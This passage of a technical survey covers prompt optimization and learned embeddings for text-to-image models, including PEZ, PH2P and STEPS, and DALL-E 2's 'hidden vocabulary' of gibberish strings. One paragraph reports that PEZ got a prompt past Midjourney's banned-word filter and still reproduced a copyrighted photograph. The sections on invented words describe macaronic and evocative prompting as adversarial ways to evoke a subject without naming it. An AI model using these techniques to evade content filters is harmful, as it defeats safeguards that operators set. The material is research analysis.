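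The experiment provides little evidence about unseen values. The validation set contains no twilight images, so the real images for the two middle rows presumably come from the training data. Doğan and colleagues also had few twilight training images and none from sunrise, and they repeated the scarce ones to balance the four intervals.

### Controls that also change the generator

Most later work adjusts the generator's weights together with the mapper. In *Learning Continuous 3D Words for Text-to-Image Generation*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2024) learned controls for sunlight, object orientation and the position of a bird's wings, in most cases from renderings of a single 3D model. They applied LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, to both the denoiser and the text encoder.

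If they had trained the control directly, their system could have treated the same dog at each angle as a different object. It would have matched the training pictures, but the control would not have worked on a horse. They avoided this by first learning a pseudo-word for the dog and then learning the control. They show that the control works on cars, horses and lions. *Compass Control* (2025), which trained the same method on one model of a sedan, reports that it generalized poorly to new objects.

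Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Compass Control*, another method for controlling orientation. When they prompted it for a Santa Claus, a dolphin or a rabbit, 94.2% of the time it instead generated one of several objects from its training set, such as a lion or a sofa. Their own system maps five camera parameters to an embedding and fine-tunes the whole generator on about 373,000 renderings of 3,111 objects, plus a smaller set of realistic scenes.

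Its horizontal angle was off by 18.1° on average, with a median of 7.6°, compared with 31.1° and 11.6° for *Compass Control*. A separate network estimated these angles, with its own average error of about 4°. Fine-tuning lowered the generator's score for giving objects the requested colour from 92.6% to 76.6%. Lu and colleagues describe the space as "endowed with explicit 3D camera structure", so their claim is that training added this structure.

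*TokenLight* (2026) encodes a light's intensity, colour, diffuseness and position as tokens and uses them to relight an existing picture. It was trained on a large synthetic dataset.

The clock experiment shows most clearly how much the mapper's design matters. Güzelant and colleagues represent each angle θ by the pair (sin θ, cos θ), which puts 359° next to 0°. A network turns the angles of both hands into one embedding per hand, and these go through a frozen text encoder. The denoiser is Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialized clock-reading network read the generated clocks.

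| Input to the generator | Both hands within 6°, range over the three readers |
|---|---|
| Time written in the prompt | 0.4–0.9% |
| Time written in the prompt, denoiser retrained with LoRA | 0.2–0.7% |
| Learned embeddings, angle given as a plain number | 0.0–0.9% |
| Learned embeddings, angle given as one of several bins | 19.6–54.9% |
| Learned embeddings, angle given as sine and cosine | 63.1–77.7% |

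Retraining the denoiser with times written as text did not help, so the training images alone do not explain the improvement. Giving the mapper the angle as a plain number did not help either. Much of the usable order therefore came from how people chose to encode the angle.

Güzelant and colleagues also trained a version that draws a given fraction of a pizza or another round object, using training fractions 5° apart. When they tested it at every whole degree, it came within 0.10 of the requested fraction 81.6% of the time, which they take as evidence that it interpolates. But 0.10 of a circle is 36°, so a system that rounded each request to the nearest training value would also pass, since it would be off by at most 2°.

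### Whether the gradation was already there

These results may mean that the generator already had a graded direction for viewpoint or daylight but no word for it. Alternatively, the mapper may have created the order by arranging separate solutions along a smooth curve. Experiments that retrain the generator cannot show which explanation is right, because the retraining may have created any order they find.

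ViewNeTI's six-photograph result is the best evidence for the first reading. The mapper outputs only token embeddings, so the ability to draw a statue from an intermediate angle has to come from the frozen generator. The pictures are also good at camera positions absent from training, so the mapper can't have merely stored one embedding per photograph.

Some of the smoothness comes from the mapper, which by construction gives similar embeddings for similar camera positions. Burgess and colleagues chose frequencies in γ that were high enough to cover the range of views and low enough to interpolate between them. The mapper had difficulty covering all the views when the frequencies were too low, and the scene's content suffered when they were too high. Trabucco and colleagues had found working embeddings for one object near those of many unrelated words. If each view also has many solutions,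 a smooth mapper may select ones that happen to lie on a curve.

The failure outside the training range fits this account better than it fits a pre-existing viewpoint direction, because one might expect moving further along such a direction to keep turning the camera. The failure is not decisive, since the mapper's output may have left that direction beyond the viewpoints in the training photographs.

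A useful control would be to assign the six photographs to the wrong camera positions, so that two opposite views of the statue have neighbouring labels. If the pictures generated between those labels showed the statue turning through the missing angles, the order of the views would come from the generator. A sudden jump or a blend of the two views would suggest that the original order had come mostly from correct labels and a smooth mapper.

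Other graded controls need no mapper. *Flat Features, Detailed Images?* (2026) adjusts the amount of detail in pictures from six diffusion transformers with a single number and no training. The method increases detail by making the squared entries of each internal feature vector more even, mainly in the middle steps of generation. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) works with an autoregressive generator, which builds a picture by predicting tokens. It needs only a short optimization, after which it adjusts attributes by arithmetic on those tokens.

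For detail, at least, the generators must already represent different degrees, although the control acts on their internal features and not on token embeddings. Detail is also an easier case than viewpoint. *Flat Features, Detailed Images?* identified the pattern by comparing features with and without prompts that ask for more detail, so words could already increase detail but couldn't finely control how much.

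## Searching for prompts made of existing tokens

Users can type a hard prompt into any text-to-image service, which they cannot do with the learned embeddings described so far. Hard prompts are also a different kind of probe, because the text encoder processed their tokens in training and only the combination is new.

### Why the search is difficult

With a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, there are 49,408⁸, or about 3.6 × 10³⁷, possible 8-token prompts. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 10²¹ years to test them all. Replacing one token at a time is more practical, since there are only 8 × 49,407 = 395,256 ways to change a single token in an 8-token prompt. But this search stops at any prompt that no single replacement improves, even if changing two tokens together would help.

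Gradients give the direction in which a token embedding should move to lower the loss, but a small step in that direction almost always ends between token embeddings, so gradients do not solve the problem directly.

One shortcut is to optimize a soft prompt freely and then project it, replacing each vector with the nearest vocabulary vector. Khashabi and colleagues found that this severely degrades soft prompts for language models. For image generation, *EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cosine between an optimized embedding and its projection often falls to 0.167, an angle of about 80 degrees, so projection discards most of the direction the optimizer found. Projection can be harmful even when it moves a vector only a short distance. For example, the vase vectors that Trabucco and colleagues found close to "cat" would all become "cat".

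The alternative is to project during the search. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for language models, uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for a token, tests each of them and keeps the best. This is expensive because every candidate requires another run of the model. Wen and colleagues therefore compare their own method with a cheaper variant, AutoPrompt-SGD, which takes an ordinary gradient step and immediately projects the result:

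P ← Proj(P − η∇L(P))

P is the list of token embeddings, L is the loss and η is the learning rate. FluentPrompt (2022) adds random noise to the step to help the search leave poor solutions, and penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability.

Both methods can get stuck when a step is too short to make a different token the nearest one. Projection then restores the old token, erasing the progress. A larger learning rate helps, but Wen and colleagues found that the right value depended heavily on the model. In their language experiments, they used rates of 1, 3 and 10 for these two methods and 0.1 to 0.5 for their own method.

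### PEZ step by step

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, keeps a continuous copy of the prompt so that small steps can add up. They took the idea from the training of neural networks with binary weights, where the optimizer also updates a continuous version of each weight. PEZ works as follows:

1. Draw the required number of token embeddings at random from the vocabulary. This list is the continuous copy, P.
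2. Project each vector in P to its nearest token embedding. Call the result P′.
3. Run the model on P′ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to P′.
4. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate, from P and not from P′.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps, then project P once more and return the tokens.

A small example shows the difference this makes. The prompt is one token long, and the vocabulary has three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The loss is the squared distance from the point (0.9, 0.2), so B is the best token, with a loss of 0.05 compared with 0.85 for A and 1.45 for C. The gradient at a point x is 2(x − (0.9, 0.2)).

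Start at A with a learning rate of 0.15. The gradient at A is (−1.8, −0.4), so the first update moves the copy to (0.27, 0.06). This point is 0.28 from A and 0.73 from B, so its nearest token is still A. AutoPrompt-SGD would return to (0, 0) and repeat the same step forever. PEZ continues from (0.27, 0.06):

| Update | Token used | Gradient at that token | Copy after the update | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
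| 1 | A | (−1.8, −0.4) | (0.27, 0.06) | A |
| 2 | A | (−1.8, −0.4) | (0.54, 0.12) | B |
| 3 | B | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.51, 0.18) | B |
| 4 | B | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.48, 0.24) | A |

PEZ reaches B after two updates but leaves it after four. The lowest point of the loss lies between the tokens, so the gradient at B is not zero and the copy keeps moving. A run that stopped after the fourth update would return A, although it had already tried B. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) avoids this in its version of PEZ by keeping the best-scoring tokens from the whole run.

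With plain gradient steps, the copy equals the starting point minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. It usually lies in a non-lexical region, but the model never processes it, so its position gives no evidence of how the model would respond there.

### Eight tokens compared with a keyword tool

To find a prompt for a given image, Wen and colleagues minimize

L = 1 − cos(f(P′), g(x))

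where f(P′) is CLIP's text vector for the projected prompt and g(x) is its image vector for the target. The search requires only CLIP's text encoder, run forwards and backwards, plus a single image vector computed in advance. It generates no pictures, which makes it much cheaper than tracing gradients through the denoiser.

The experiments used 100 images sampled from each of four datasets: LAION (pictures from the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated art). Each search ran for 3,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer and OpenCLIP ViT-H, the CLIP model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2 uses. Stable Diffusion then generated pictures from the resulting prompts. A larger model that was not used in the search, OpenCLIP ViT-G, scored how similar these pictures were to the originals. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

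| Prompt | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | About 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

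CLIP Interrogator captions an image and appends keywords that match it well, drawn from a bank of 5,265 artist names and 100,970 phrases. On LAION, PEZ scores within 0.01 of CLIP Interrogator with about a tenth of the tokens. CLIP Interrogator has a large lead on Lexica.art, mostly because its bank contains most of the phrases in the Lexica.art prompts. When Wen and colleagues restricted PEZ to tokens from that bank, PEZ's score on Lexica.art rose to 0.740. PEZ scores higher than CLIP Interrogator on portraits, for which the bank has few suitable words.

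Cutting the tool's output to 8 tokens makes it much worse, but the tool was not built to write short prompts. AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt are fairer baselines, and PEZ scores only 0.003 to 0.009 higher than the better of them. The continuous copy therefore improves quality only slightly on this task. Its main benefit may be that the learning rate needs less tuning.

### Why the soft prompt failed

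The soft prompt's low score is surprising because it was far less constrained than the hard prompts, and because CLIP and Stable Diffusion 2 share a text encoder. Wen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts transfer worse than all the hard-prompt methods, which slightly overstates the result. The soft prompt scores far below PEZ on every dataset, but it beats the 8-token version of CLIP Interrogator on Celeb-A and Lexica.art.

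A likely reason is that CLIP's text vector comes only from the encoder output at the end token, while the denoiser uses the outputs at all 77 positions. The final outputs at the eight learned positions therefore have no effect on the loss, so the optimizer can leave them unlike any the denoiser was trained on.

PEZ has the same mismatch, since it also optimizes only the pooled vector, yet its hard prompts work. This is probably because they are made of existing tokens. If a prompt contains "campfire", the encoder output at that position will resemble outputs from which the denoiser learned to draw campfires, whatever loss was used to choose the word. The output for a free vector may not resemble anything the denoiser saw in training. The failure therefore seems to require both a loss that ignores most of the encoder output and an input that is not limited to existing tokens.

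Results from textual inversion support this reading. Its pseudo-words are also free vectors, but they work in the generator because they are trained with a loss that passes through the denoiser. PALAVRA's CLIP loss does not, which is why its pseudo-words produced malformed objects.

This explanation is incomplete, because *STEDiff* found that a single end-token output gives the denoiser much of a prompt's meaning. If the soft prompt's end-token output were like that of a good caption, the picture should at least show the right subject. Perhaps that output is also abnormal. The loss constrains only the cosine between one image vector and the output multiplied by a matrix, and in 1,024 dimensions many very different vectors have the same cosine.

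To distinguish these possibilities, someone could keep the soft prompt's outputs at the end token and the padding, but replace those at the eight learned positions with outputs from an empty prompt. If the right subject appeared, the outputs at the learned positions would be the cause of the failure. If it didn't, the end-token output would also be contributing.

### Prompt length and the modality gap

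Wen and colleagues also varied the length of PEZ prompts. Longer prompts always reached a lower training loss, but the generated images were most similar to the target images at about 16 tokens. They describe this as overfitting, in which the extra tokens improve the fit to the CLIP model used in the search without improving the generated images.

PEZ's problem with long prompts must come partly from how it chooses the extra tokens, because the generator can evidently make use of long prompts from CLIP Interrogator. On LAION, CLIP Interrogator's similarity rose from 0.539 with 8 tokens to 0.650 with 16, 0.694 with 32 and 0.707 with about 77, and it rose at every step on the other three datasets too. Long prompts may still overload the denoiser to some extent, since every token competes for attention.

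CLIP's training leaves room for such a problem. For image i in a batch, the loss is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and caption j, and τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between captions. Adding the same number to every cosine in the batch multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the loss does not change. An image has to be closer to its own caption than to the others, but the two vectors do not have to be close in absolute terms. In trained CLIP models, image vectors and text vectors in fact lie in separate regions, a pattern known as the modality gap. A good caption often has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its image.

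PEZ's loss has no competing images or captions, so it rewards any increase in the cosine. Write the cosine between a prompt P and its target image x as

s(P, x) = m(P) + [s(P, x) − m(P)]

where m(P) is the prompt's average cosine with a large collection of unrelated images. Only the term in brackets concerns the target in particular. A prompt can also lower the loss by raising m(P), which amounts to moving its text vector across the gap towards images in general. This says nothing about a milky way or a campfire.

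Longer prompts give the search more ways to move the pooled vector toward the image region. There are about 10⁷⁵ prompts of 16 tokens, and tokens that contribute nothing to the subject may still move the vector slightly closer. The denoiser still receives an output for each of these tokens. Soft prompts can presumably move even farther across the gap because their vectors are not restricted to the vocabulary, so this may also have contributed to their failure.

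This explanation of the length effect is a hypothesis that Wen and colleagues did not test. One test would be to measure the cosine similarity between PEZ prompts and unrelated images. If the average rises with prompt length as quickly as the similarity to the target does, the extra tokens are mostly closing the gap. Another would be to add unrelated images to the search loss, as Trabucco and colleagues did for their classifier, and see whether the best prompt length increases.

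Wen and colleagues use one loss that avoids the gap because it compares two text vectors. To shorten an existing prompt, they search for fewer tokens whose text vector matches that of the original. Even prompts of only three or four tokens gave pictures similar in concept to the originals, so a few tokens can be enough for the main subject. Wen and colleagues did not use this loss to make prompts longer, so their results don't show whether overfitting persists without the gap.

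### Hard and soft prompts in other models

Trabucco and colleagues' experiments showed that learned vectors are difficult to move between models. A hard prompt transfers as text, and the new model looks up its own embedding for each token.

To measure the benefit with language models, Wen and colleagues searched for 10-token prompts that made GPT-2 Large classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each method, they took the five prompts with the highest validation accuracy and tried them in other models without further training. They also ran a version of PEZ with a small penalty on improbable text, like the one in FluentPrompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "No prompt" means the model received only the sentence in a fixed template.

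| Prompt | GPT-2 Large (searched) | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL | OPT 2.7B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 80.84 | 73.85 | 52.75 | 72.48 | 58.72 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.56 | 78.19 | 56.01 | 73.69 | 65.28 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33 | 78.53 | 55.64 | 70.39 | 61.74 |
| PEZ | 88.12 | 77.80 | 61.12 | 76.93 | 71.72 |
| PEZ with fluency penalty | 88.05 | 79.72 | 63.30 | 77.18 | 72.39 |

A soft prompt reached 93.35% on GPT-2 Large, about five points above the hard prompts. On a task of sorting news articles into four topics, the difference was almost 16 points. So restricting prompts to existing tokens lowers performance on the original model, by an amount that depends on the task.

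The three search methods are almost tied on GPT-2 Large but differ by up to 10 points on OPT 6.7B. A high score on the model used for the search therefore does not show how well a prompt will transfer to other models. The fluency penalty improved transfer slightly in every case, although most differences are smaller than the standard errors. Its effect looks larger on the news task, where accuracy on GPT-2 XL was 67.59% with the penalty and 59.45% without it, but the results without the penalty varied widely between prompts (standard deviation 8.63 points).

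The evidence for image generators is less systematic. Wen and colleagues' main image test measures transfer only in a limited way, because the search and the generator share a text encoder. They also give an example from Midjourney, a commercial service that had banned prompts containing "Afghan" because of a copyright issue with a famous photograph. PEZ got past this word filter with a prompt that still made Midjourney reproduce the photograph, even though the search never used the model's internals.

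Other reports suggest that being able to type a prompt into another model does not ensure that it works there. Li and colleagues found that sample pictures made from PEZ prompts in DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 2.0 often missed the intended content. He, Robey and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, likewise say that automated prompt methods often have trouble with transfer. Their method, PRISM, has a language model write and revise candidate prompts using feedback on the results, so it does not need the generator's gradients.

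### Using the generator's own loss

PEZ needs an image encoder that shares a space with the text encoder. PH2P, by Mahajan and colleagues, does not, because it minimizes the same denoising loss as textual inversion. The denoiser receives the text encoder's full output, so this loss avoids the mismatch between pooled and per-token outputs. Like PEZ, PH2P computes each gradient at the projected tokens and applies the update to a continuous copy of the prompt.

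PH2P also differs from PEZ in using only noise levels from 500 upwards, because the loss barely depends on the prompt at low levels. Mahajan and colleagues found that adding levels below about 500 recovered no new content from the image and sometimes introduced special characters into the prompt.

The second difference is the optimizer. The gradient reaches the token embeddings only after passing back through the whole denoiser and the text encoder, and by then it is very small. PH2P uses L-BFGS, which takes curvature into account. In one dimension, the idea is Newton's update

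x ← x − L′(x) / L″(x)

where a small slope L′ can still produce a large step if the slope changes slowly. Computing all the second derivatives would be too expensive for a prompt with thousands of numbers, so L-BFGS estimates their effect from the last few steps and the changes in the gradient between them. These estimates work best when the loss is not too noisy, which may be another reason to restrict the noise levels.

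Mahajan and colleagues tested PH2P with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 images from the validation sets, using five seeds. On COCO, images generated from PH2P's prompts had a CLIP similarity of 0.77 to the originals, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. On SUN, a collection of scenes, the scores were 0.77 and 0.70. PH2P's lead is more convincing because PEZ, unlike PH2P, optimizes a CLIP score. PH2P's prompts were also slightly closer to human captions on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning between texts, scoring 0.820 compared with 0.802 for PEZ.

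The generator's own loss was not enough to produce this lead, however:

| Version | CLIP similarity on COCO |
|---|---|
| PH2P | 0.77 |
| PH2P with all noise levels | 0.72 |
| PH2P with Adam in place of L-BFGS | 0.65 |
| PEZ | 0.72 |

PH2P only matches PEZ when it uses all noise levels, and it does much worse with Adam. If the mismatch between pooled and per-token outputs were PEZ's main limitation, removing it should have helped in these versions too. Either the mismatch does little harm to hard prompts, or the denoiser's small, noisy gradients cancel the benefit of removing it. The low score with Adam also shows that a search can fail because of the optimizer, since good prompts existed for the same images and generator.

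The loss can also include a term for an image to avoid. Mahajan and colleagues subtract the denoising loss for a second picture, so the search favours tokens that fit the first picture but fit the second badly. In their examples, the resulting prompts keep most of a scene and remove one element.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* optimizes prompts without a target image. It inserts a few adjustable tokens near the end of a given prompt, runs one denoising step at a fixed noise level, and passes the denoiser's internal features to a classifier for an attribute such as gender. It then uses PEZ-style updates to search for tokens that push the classifier towards a chosen output. PEZ-style updates can therefore work with very different losses, as long as gradients can reach the tokens.

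### STEPS and the current scores

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *STEPS* both to rounding continuous vectors and to replacing tokens one at a time. Their method estimates which prompts are likely to be good. A complete table for 8-token prompts would need 3.6 × 10³⁷ probabilities, one per prompt, so they use a low-rank approximation, which builds the table from much smaller ones.

In the simplest case, the choice at each position is independent of the others. The probability of a prompt is then the product of eight numbers, and eight lists of 49,408 entries replace the full table. Higher ranks add numbers and let the choice at one position depend on the rest. Qiu and colleagues estimate the probabilities in sequence and limit memory use by sampling from a reduced set of prompts. They report that their method gives better pictures and better transfer between models than earlier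 methods.

Later comparisons have produced conflicting results on how well STEPS works. The table shows CLIP similarity on COCO from three evaluations, the latest from *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026). It also includes VGD, which has a language model write the prompt one token at a time, using CLIP scores to guide each choice.

| Method | Mahajan and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Buchnick and colleagues |
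|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.72 | 0.745 | 0.73 |
| PH2P | 0.77 | 0.789 | – |
| STEPS | – | 0.687 | 0.76 |
| VGD | – | 0.725 | 0.73 |
| PRISM | – | 0.759 | – |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because the evaluations used different images and scoring models. Li and colleagues rank STEPS well below PEZ, while Buchnick and colleagues rank it above. The same reversal appears on photographs from Flickr, where STEPS scored 0.684 and PEZ 0.722 in the first evaluation, but 0.77 and 0.74 in the second. Different search budgets could explain this, since Li and colleagues describe STEPS as working with a fixed number of queries. Both evaluations used only 100 images per dataset, so the ranking of the two methods is unsettled.

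PH2P's advantage over PEZ is better supported, because Li and colleagues also found it on COCO, LAION and Flickr. It disappears on DiffusionDB, a set of images generated from real users' prompts, where PEZ scored 0.766 and PH2P 0.742. PRISM scored highest there, at 0.822.

Starting from a caption instead of random tokens makes little difference to the pictures. On a subset of the Flickr images, Li and colleagues found that it changed PEZ's CLIP similarity from 0.714 to 0.713 and PH2P's from 0.735 to 0.744. The updates gradually replace the caption's words with other tokens. When Wen and colleagues started prompts for language models from task words, every token likewise moved away from those words. The readability of the final prompt thus depends mainly on the loss and the set of allowed tokens, and a good starting point helps only a little.

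Newer searches put fluency into the method itself. *Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly* (2026) searches for hard prompts with a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several rounds of revision. For language tasks, Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, treat the problem as sampling from the distribution

p(prompt | examples) ∝ p(examples | prompt) · p(prompt)

where the first factor rewards prompts that explain the examples and the second, from a language model, rewards fluent text. Gradients suggest which tokens to change, but the method draws prompts at random in proportion to their probability instead of always moving towards the best one. FluentPrompt had combined the same ingredients of gradients, noise and fluency in 2022.

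Fluent descriptions by vision-language models now match or beat most of these token searches. Buchnick and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 60 descriptions of each image and kept the one whose pictures scored best, which gave 0.79 on COCO. Evolving the descriptions over several rounds, with the same total number of prompts, raised this to 0.83. Both results used FLUX.2-klein-4B, a newer image generator than those used with the older methods, which may explain part of the lead. On portraits, the 60 descriptions gave 0.64, the same as PEZ and slightly below STEPS at 0.65.

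## What the nonsense in a prompt contributes

Some tokens in a PEZ prompt are plain words, so it is easy to see why a prompt containing "campfire" produces a campfire. It is harder to explain how a string with no recognizable word can produce a particular subject. The best-known example of such a string came from an image generator's own pictures.

### Gibberish from DALL-E 2's pictures

DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling. When a prompt called for writing in the picture, the model usually drew letters that formed no words. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, typed such letters back in as prompts. They could only send prompts to the model and look at the results, so their procedure was simple:

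1. Ask for a picture that should contain writing about some subject, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles."
2. Read the letters in the picture by eye and copy them out.
3. Enter them as a new prompt and see what the resulting pictures have in common.

The farmers' subtitles contained "Vicootes", which produced pictures of vegetables when used as a prompt, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced pictures of birds. Repeating the experiment gave "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". About half of the pictures from that prompt showed bugs, and most of the others showed different animals. A picture of two whales talking about food contained something like "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", which produced pictures of seafood.

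The strings also sometimes worked inside English sentences. When Daras and Dimakis put "eating" between the bird string and the bug string, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. When they asked for the bird string in different styles, the pictures kept showing something that flies, though it was sometimes an insect.

Daras and Dimakis concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. This means both that a string reliably evokes a subject and that the string appears in the model's pictures of that subject. The bird string is the best example for the first claim. They call it much more robust than the others but give no count of how often it worked. They also say that the copied text sometimes led to random pictures and that finding robust strings takes a lot of experimentation.

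Trying many strings and keeping the successes can produce examples by luck. Suppose one random string in twenty gives consistent pictures. Someone who tries 60 strings would find three on average, and would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A fair test would compare strings derived from pictures with strings that people made up without looking at any pictures.

The second claim drew the sharper objection. On Twitter, Bach (2022) accepted that the string produced birds but called its connection to the writing in the pictures spurious. He said DALL-E 2 pieces letter shapes together too imprecisely to spell consistently, so the "secret words" come out different every time. In a vocabulary, the same string would recur. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports that Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, also denied that DALL-E had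 a secret language, or at least that anyone had found one.

The copying step adds more uncertainty because a person has to decide which letters a distorted picture shows. In the tweet that HotHardware quotes, the bird string ends in "-tars", while the paper has "-tais". This may be a typo. But if both spellings produce birds, parts of the string must be causing the effect, since the two strings as a whole are different.

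Daras and Dimakis concede in their paper that the method may work for only a few strings, but argue that even a few would be a serious problem, because a model that behaves unpredictably on odd inputs is hard to trust or interpret. This is a reasonable point, but it no longer depends on the strings forming a vocabulary. The farmers' conversation is also weak evidence for a vocabulary. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers are discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables, but one could tell a similar story about rabbits, rain or a tractor.

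### Names in pieces

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, produced similar effects on purpose. He took words for the same thing in several languages and joined parts of them into a new word. When he combined parts of the words for "birds" in German ("Vögel"), Italian ("uccelli"), French ("oiseaux") and Spanish ("pájaros") into "uccoisegeljaros", DALL-E 2 drew birds. He calls this macaronic prompting, after the term for writing that mixes languages.

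He then tried some of the words on DALL-E mini, a different generator despite the name. It does not use diffusion, was trained on different data, and may split the same string into different tokens.

| Invented word | Source words | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | mariposa, farfalla, Schmetterling | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | farfalla, papillon, mariposa, Schmetterling | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
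| voiscellpajaraux | Vögel, oiseaux, uccelli, pájaros | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Eidechse, lucertola, lagarto, lézard | Lizards | Houses |

The two butterfly words share most of their letters, but only one of them produced a butterfly in DALL-E mini. Millière suggests that larger models may respond to such words more readily, because he found words that worked only in DALL-E 2 and none that worked only in DALL-E mini. But if he chose the words because they worked in DALL-E 2, the same pattern would appear regardless of model size. He shows sample pictures, which he says he did not select for quality, but reports no success rates.

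These words avoid the English name but still come close to naming the thing. "Maripofarterling" joins the first six letters of the Spanish "mariposa", the start of the Italian "farfalla" and the second half of the German "Schmetterling". A reader who knows Spanish and German might well guess that it means "butterfly".

Millière's other technique, evocative prompting, uses invented words that resemble a certain kind of word but need not contain any piece of an actual name. "Vacyloraxin" resembles the name of a medicine, and DALL-E 2 drew medicines. "Woldenbüchel" produced German or Austrian villages, and made-up Latin in the two-word form of species names produced living things. Such words don't identify a particular medicine or species, and the pictures were correspondingly vague. Adding English fragments made the pictures more specific. "Flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects, and "watosus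 swimensis" produced aquatic animals.

An invented word can belong to both types at once. DALL-E mini drew French-looking houses for "voiscellpajaraux", a word that itself looks French. Millière points out that DALL-E mini may have responded to the general look of the spelling, whereas DALL-E 2 responded to the parts of the word.

Both explanations could apply to "Apoploe vesrreaitais". It has the form of a species name, and Millière notes that parts of it resemble the beginnings of two Latin names for bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). He suggests that tokens shared with those names may account for some of the effect. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled words from other languages and found none, but that search could easily miss a string that contains only the beginnings of two technical terms. The form of a species name may also explain the results for the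 bug string, since that string produced an animal of some kind most of the time but a bug only half the time.

Millière offers the shared tokens as a possible explanation. One could easily test it by keeping "Apoploe" and changing the rest, then keeping "vesrreaitais" and changing the beginning. If prompts with "Apo" and "plo" still produced birds with many different endings, the explanation would be right.

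### How fragments can add up to a subject

Daras and Dimakis conjecture that CLIP's text encoder gives the bird string a vector close to that of "bird". That would explain the pictures but not how the vector got there. Subword tokens suggest a route:

1. CLIP's tokenizer gets its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token, and rare words stay in pieces.
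2. A training caption with a rare word such as "Ploceidae" therefore reaches the encoder as several tokens. To match the caption with a photograph of a weaver, the encoder has to recognize the bird from that sequence.
3. Some pieces occur in many captions of bird pictures and in few others. Training makes the encoder treat them as evidence of a bird, even when the rest of the word is unfamiliar.
4. An invented word can combine several such pieces. Each one moves the encoder's output a little towards the outputs for captions about birds.
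5. The image generator receives an output similar to that of a bird caption and draws a bird.

A simple probability model shows how quickly weak evidence can accumulate. If the pieces occur independently of each other, then

odds(bird | pieces) = odds(bird) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where rᵢ is the number of times more common piece i is in captions of bird pictures than in other captions. Take invented numbers: the odds of a bird are 1 to 1,000 before reading anything, and every piece is ten times more common with birds. One piece raises the probability only to about 1%, so on its own it hardly suggests a bird. Two pieces raise it to 9%, three to 50% and four to 91%. The string as a whole then points clearly to a bird although no part of it does.

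The encoder does not literally multiply these ratios, and it also uses the order of the pieces. But this simplified model explains why a word can fail in another generator. A different tokenizer splits the string in different places, and the new pieces may be neutral or suggest a different subject, such as mushrooms.

Shared tokens may not be the whole explanation. Millière found that "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" worked as well as "uccoisegeljaros", although he had cut the source words without regard to CLIP's token boundaries. When the tokenizer divides the new strings, some of the resulting tokens may not occur in any of the source words. Perhaps enough shared tokens survive, or the encoder may have learned something about spelling that doesn't depend on exact tokens, since web captions contain many typos that cause the tokenizer to split familiar words in unfamiliar ways.

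### What an optimized prompt consists of

An optimizer can exploit the same associations without any information about languages. PEZ prompts usually mix several kinds of token, and the two strings that Wen and colleagues found for artists' styles contain most of these kinds. Wen and colleagues optimized each string to fit several pictures in one style, then put it into a template such as "a tiger in the style of".

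| Kind of token | Examples from the two style prompts |
|---|---|
| Plain words for the medium or subject | watercolor, illustration, anime, paints, stargazing |
| Fragments | "illustr", twice in a row, and "encapsul" |
| Names | yokohama, camila, irvin |
| Words run together, as in a hashtag | internationalwomensday |
| Apparent filler | latest, sma |

Both strings evoke a style without naming the artist whose pictures they imitate. But a person who wanted this style would probably start with "watercolor illustration" too. The doubled fragment "illustr" also makes some sense, because it begins "illustration" and "illustrator", and repeating a token may strengthen its effect.

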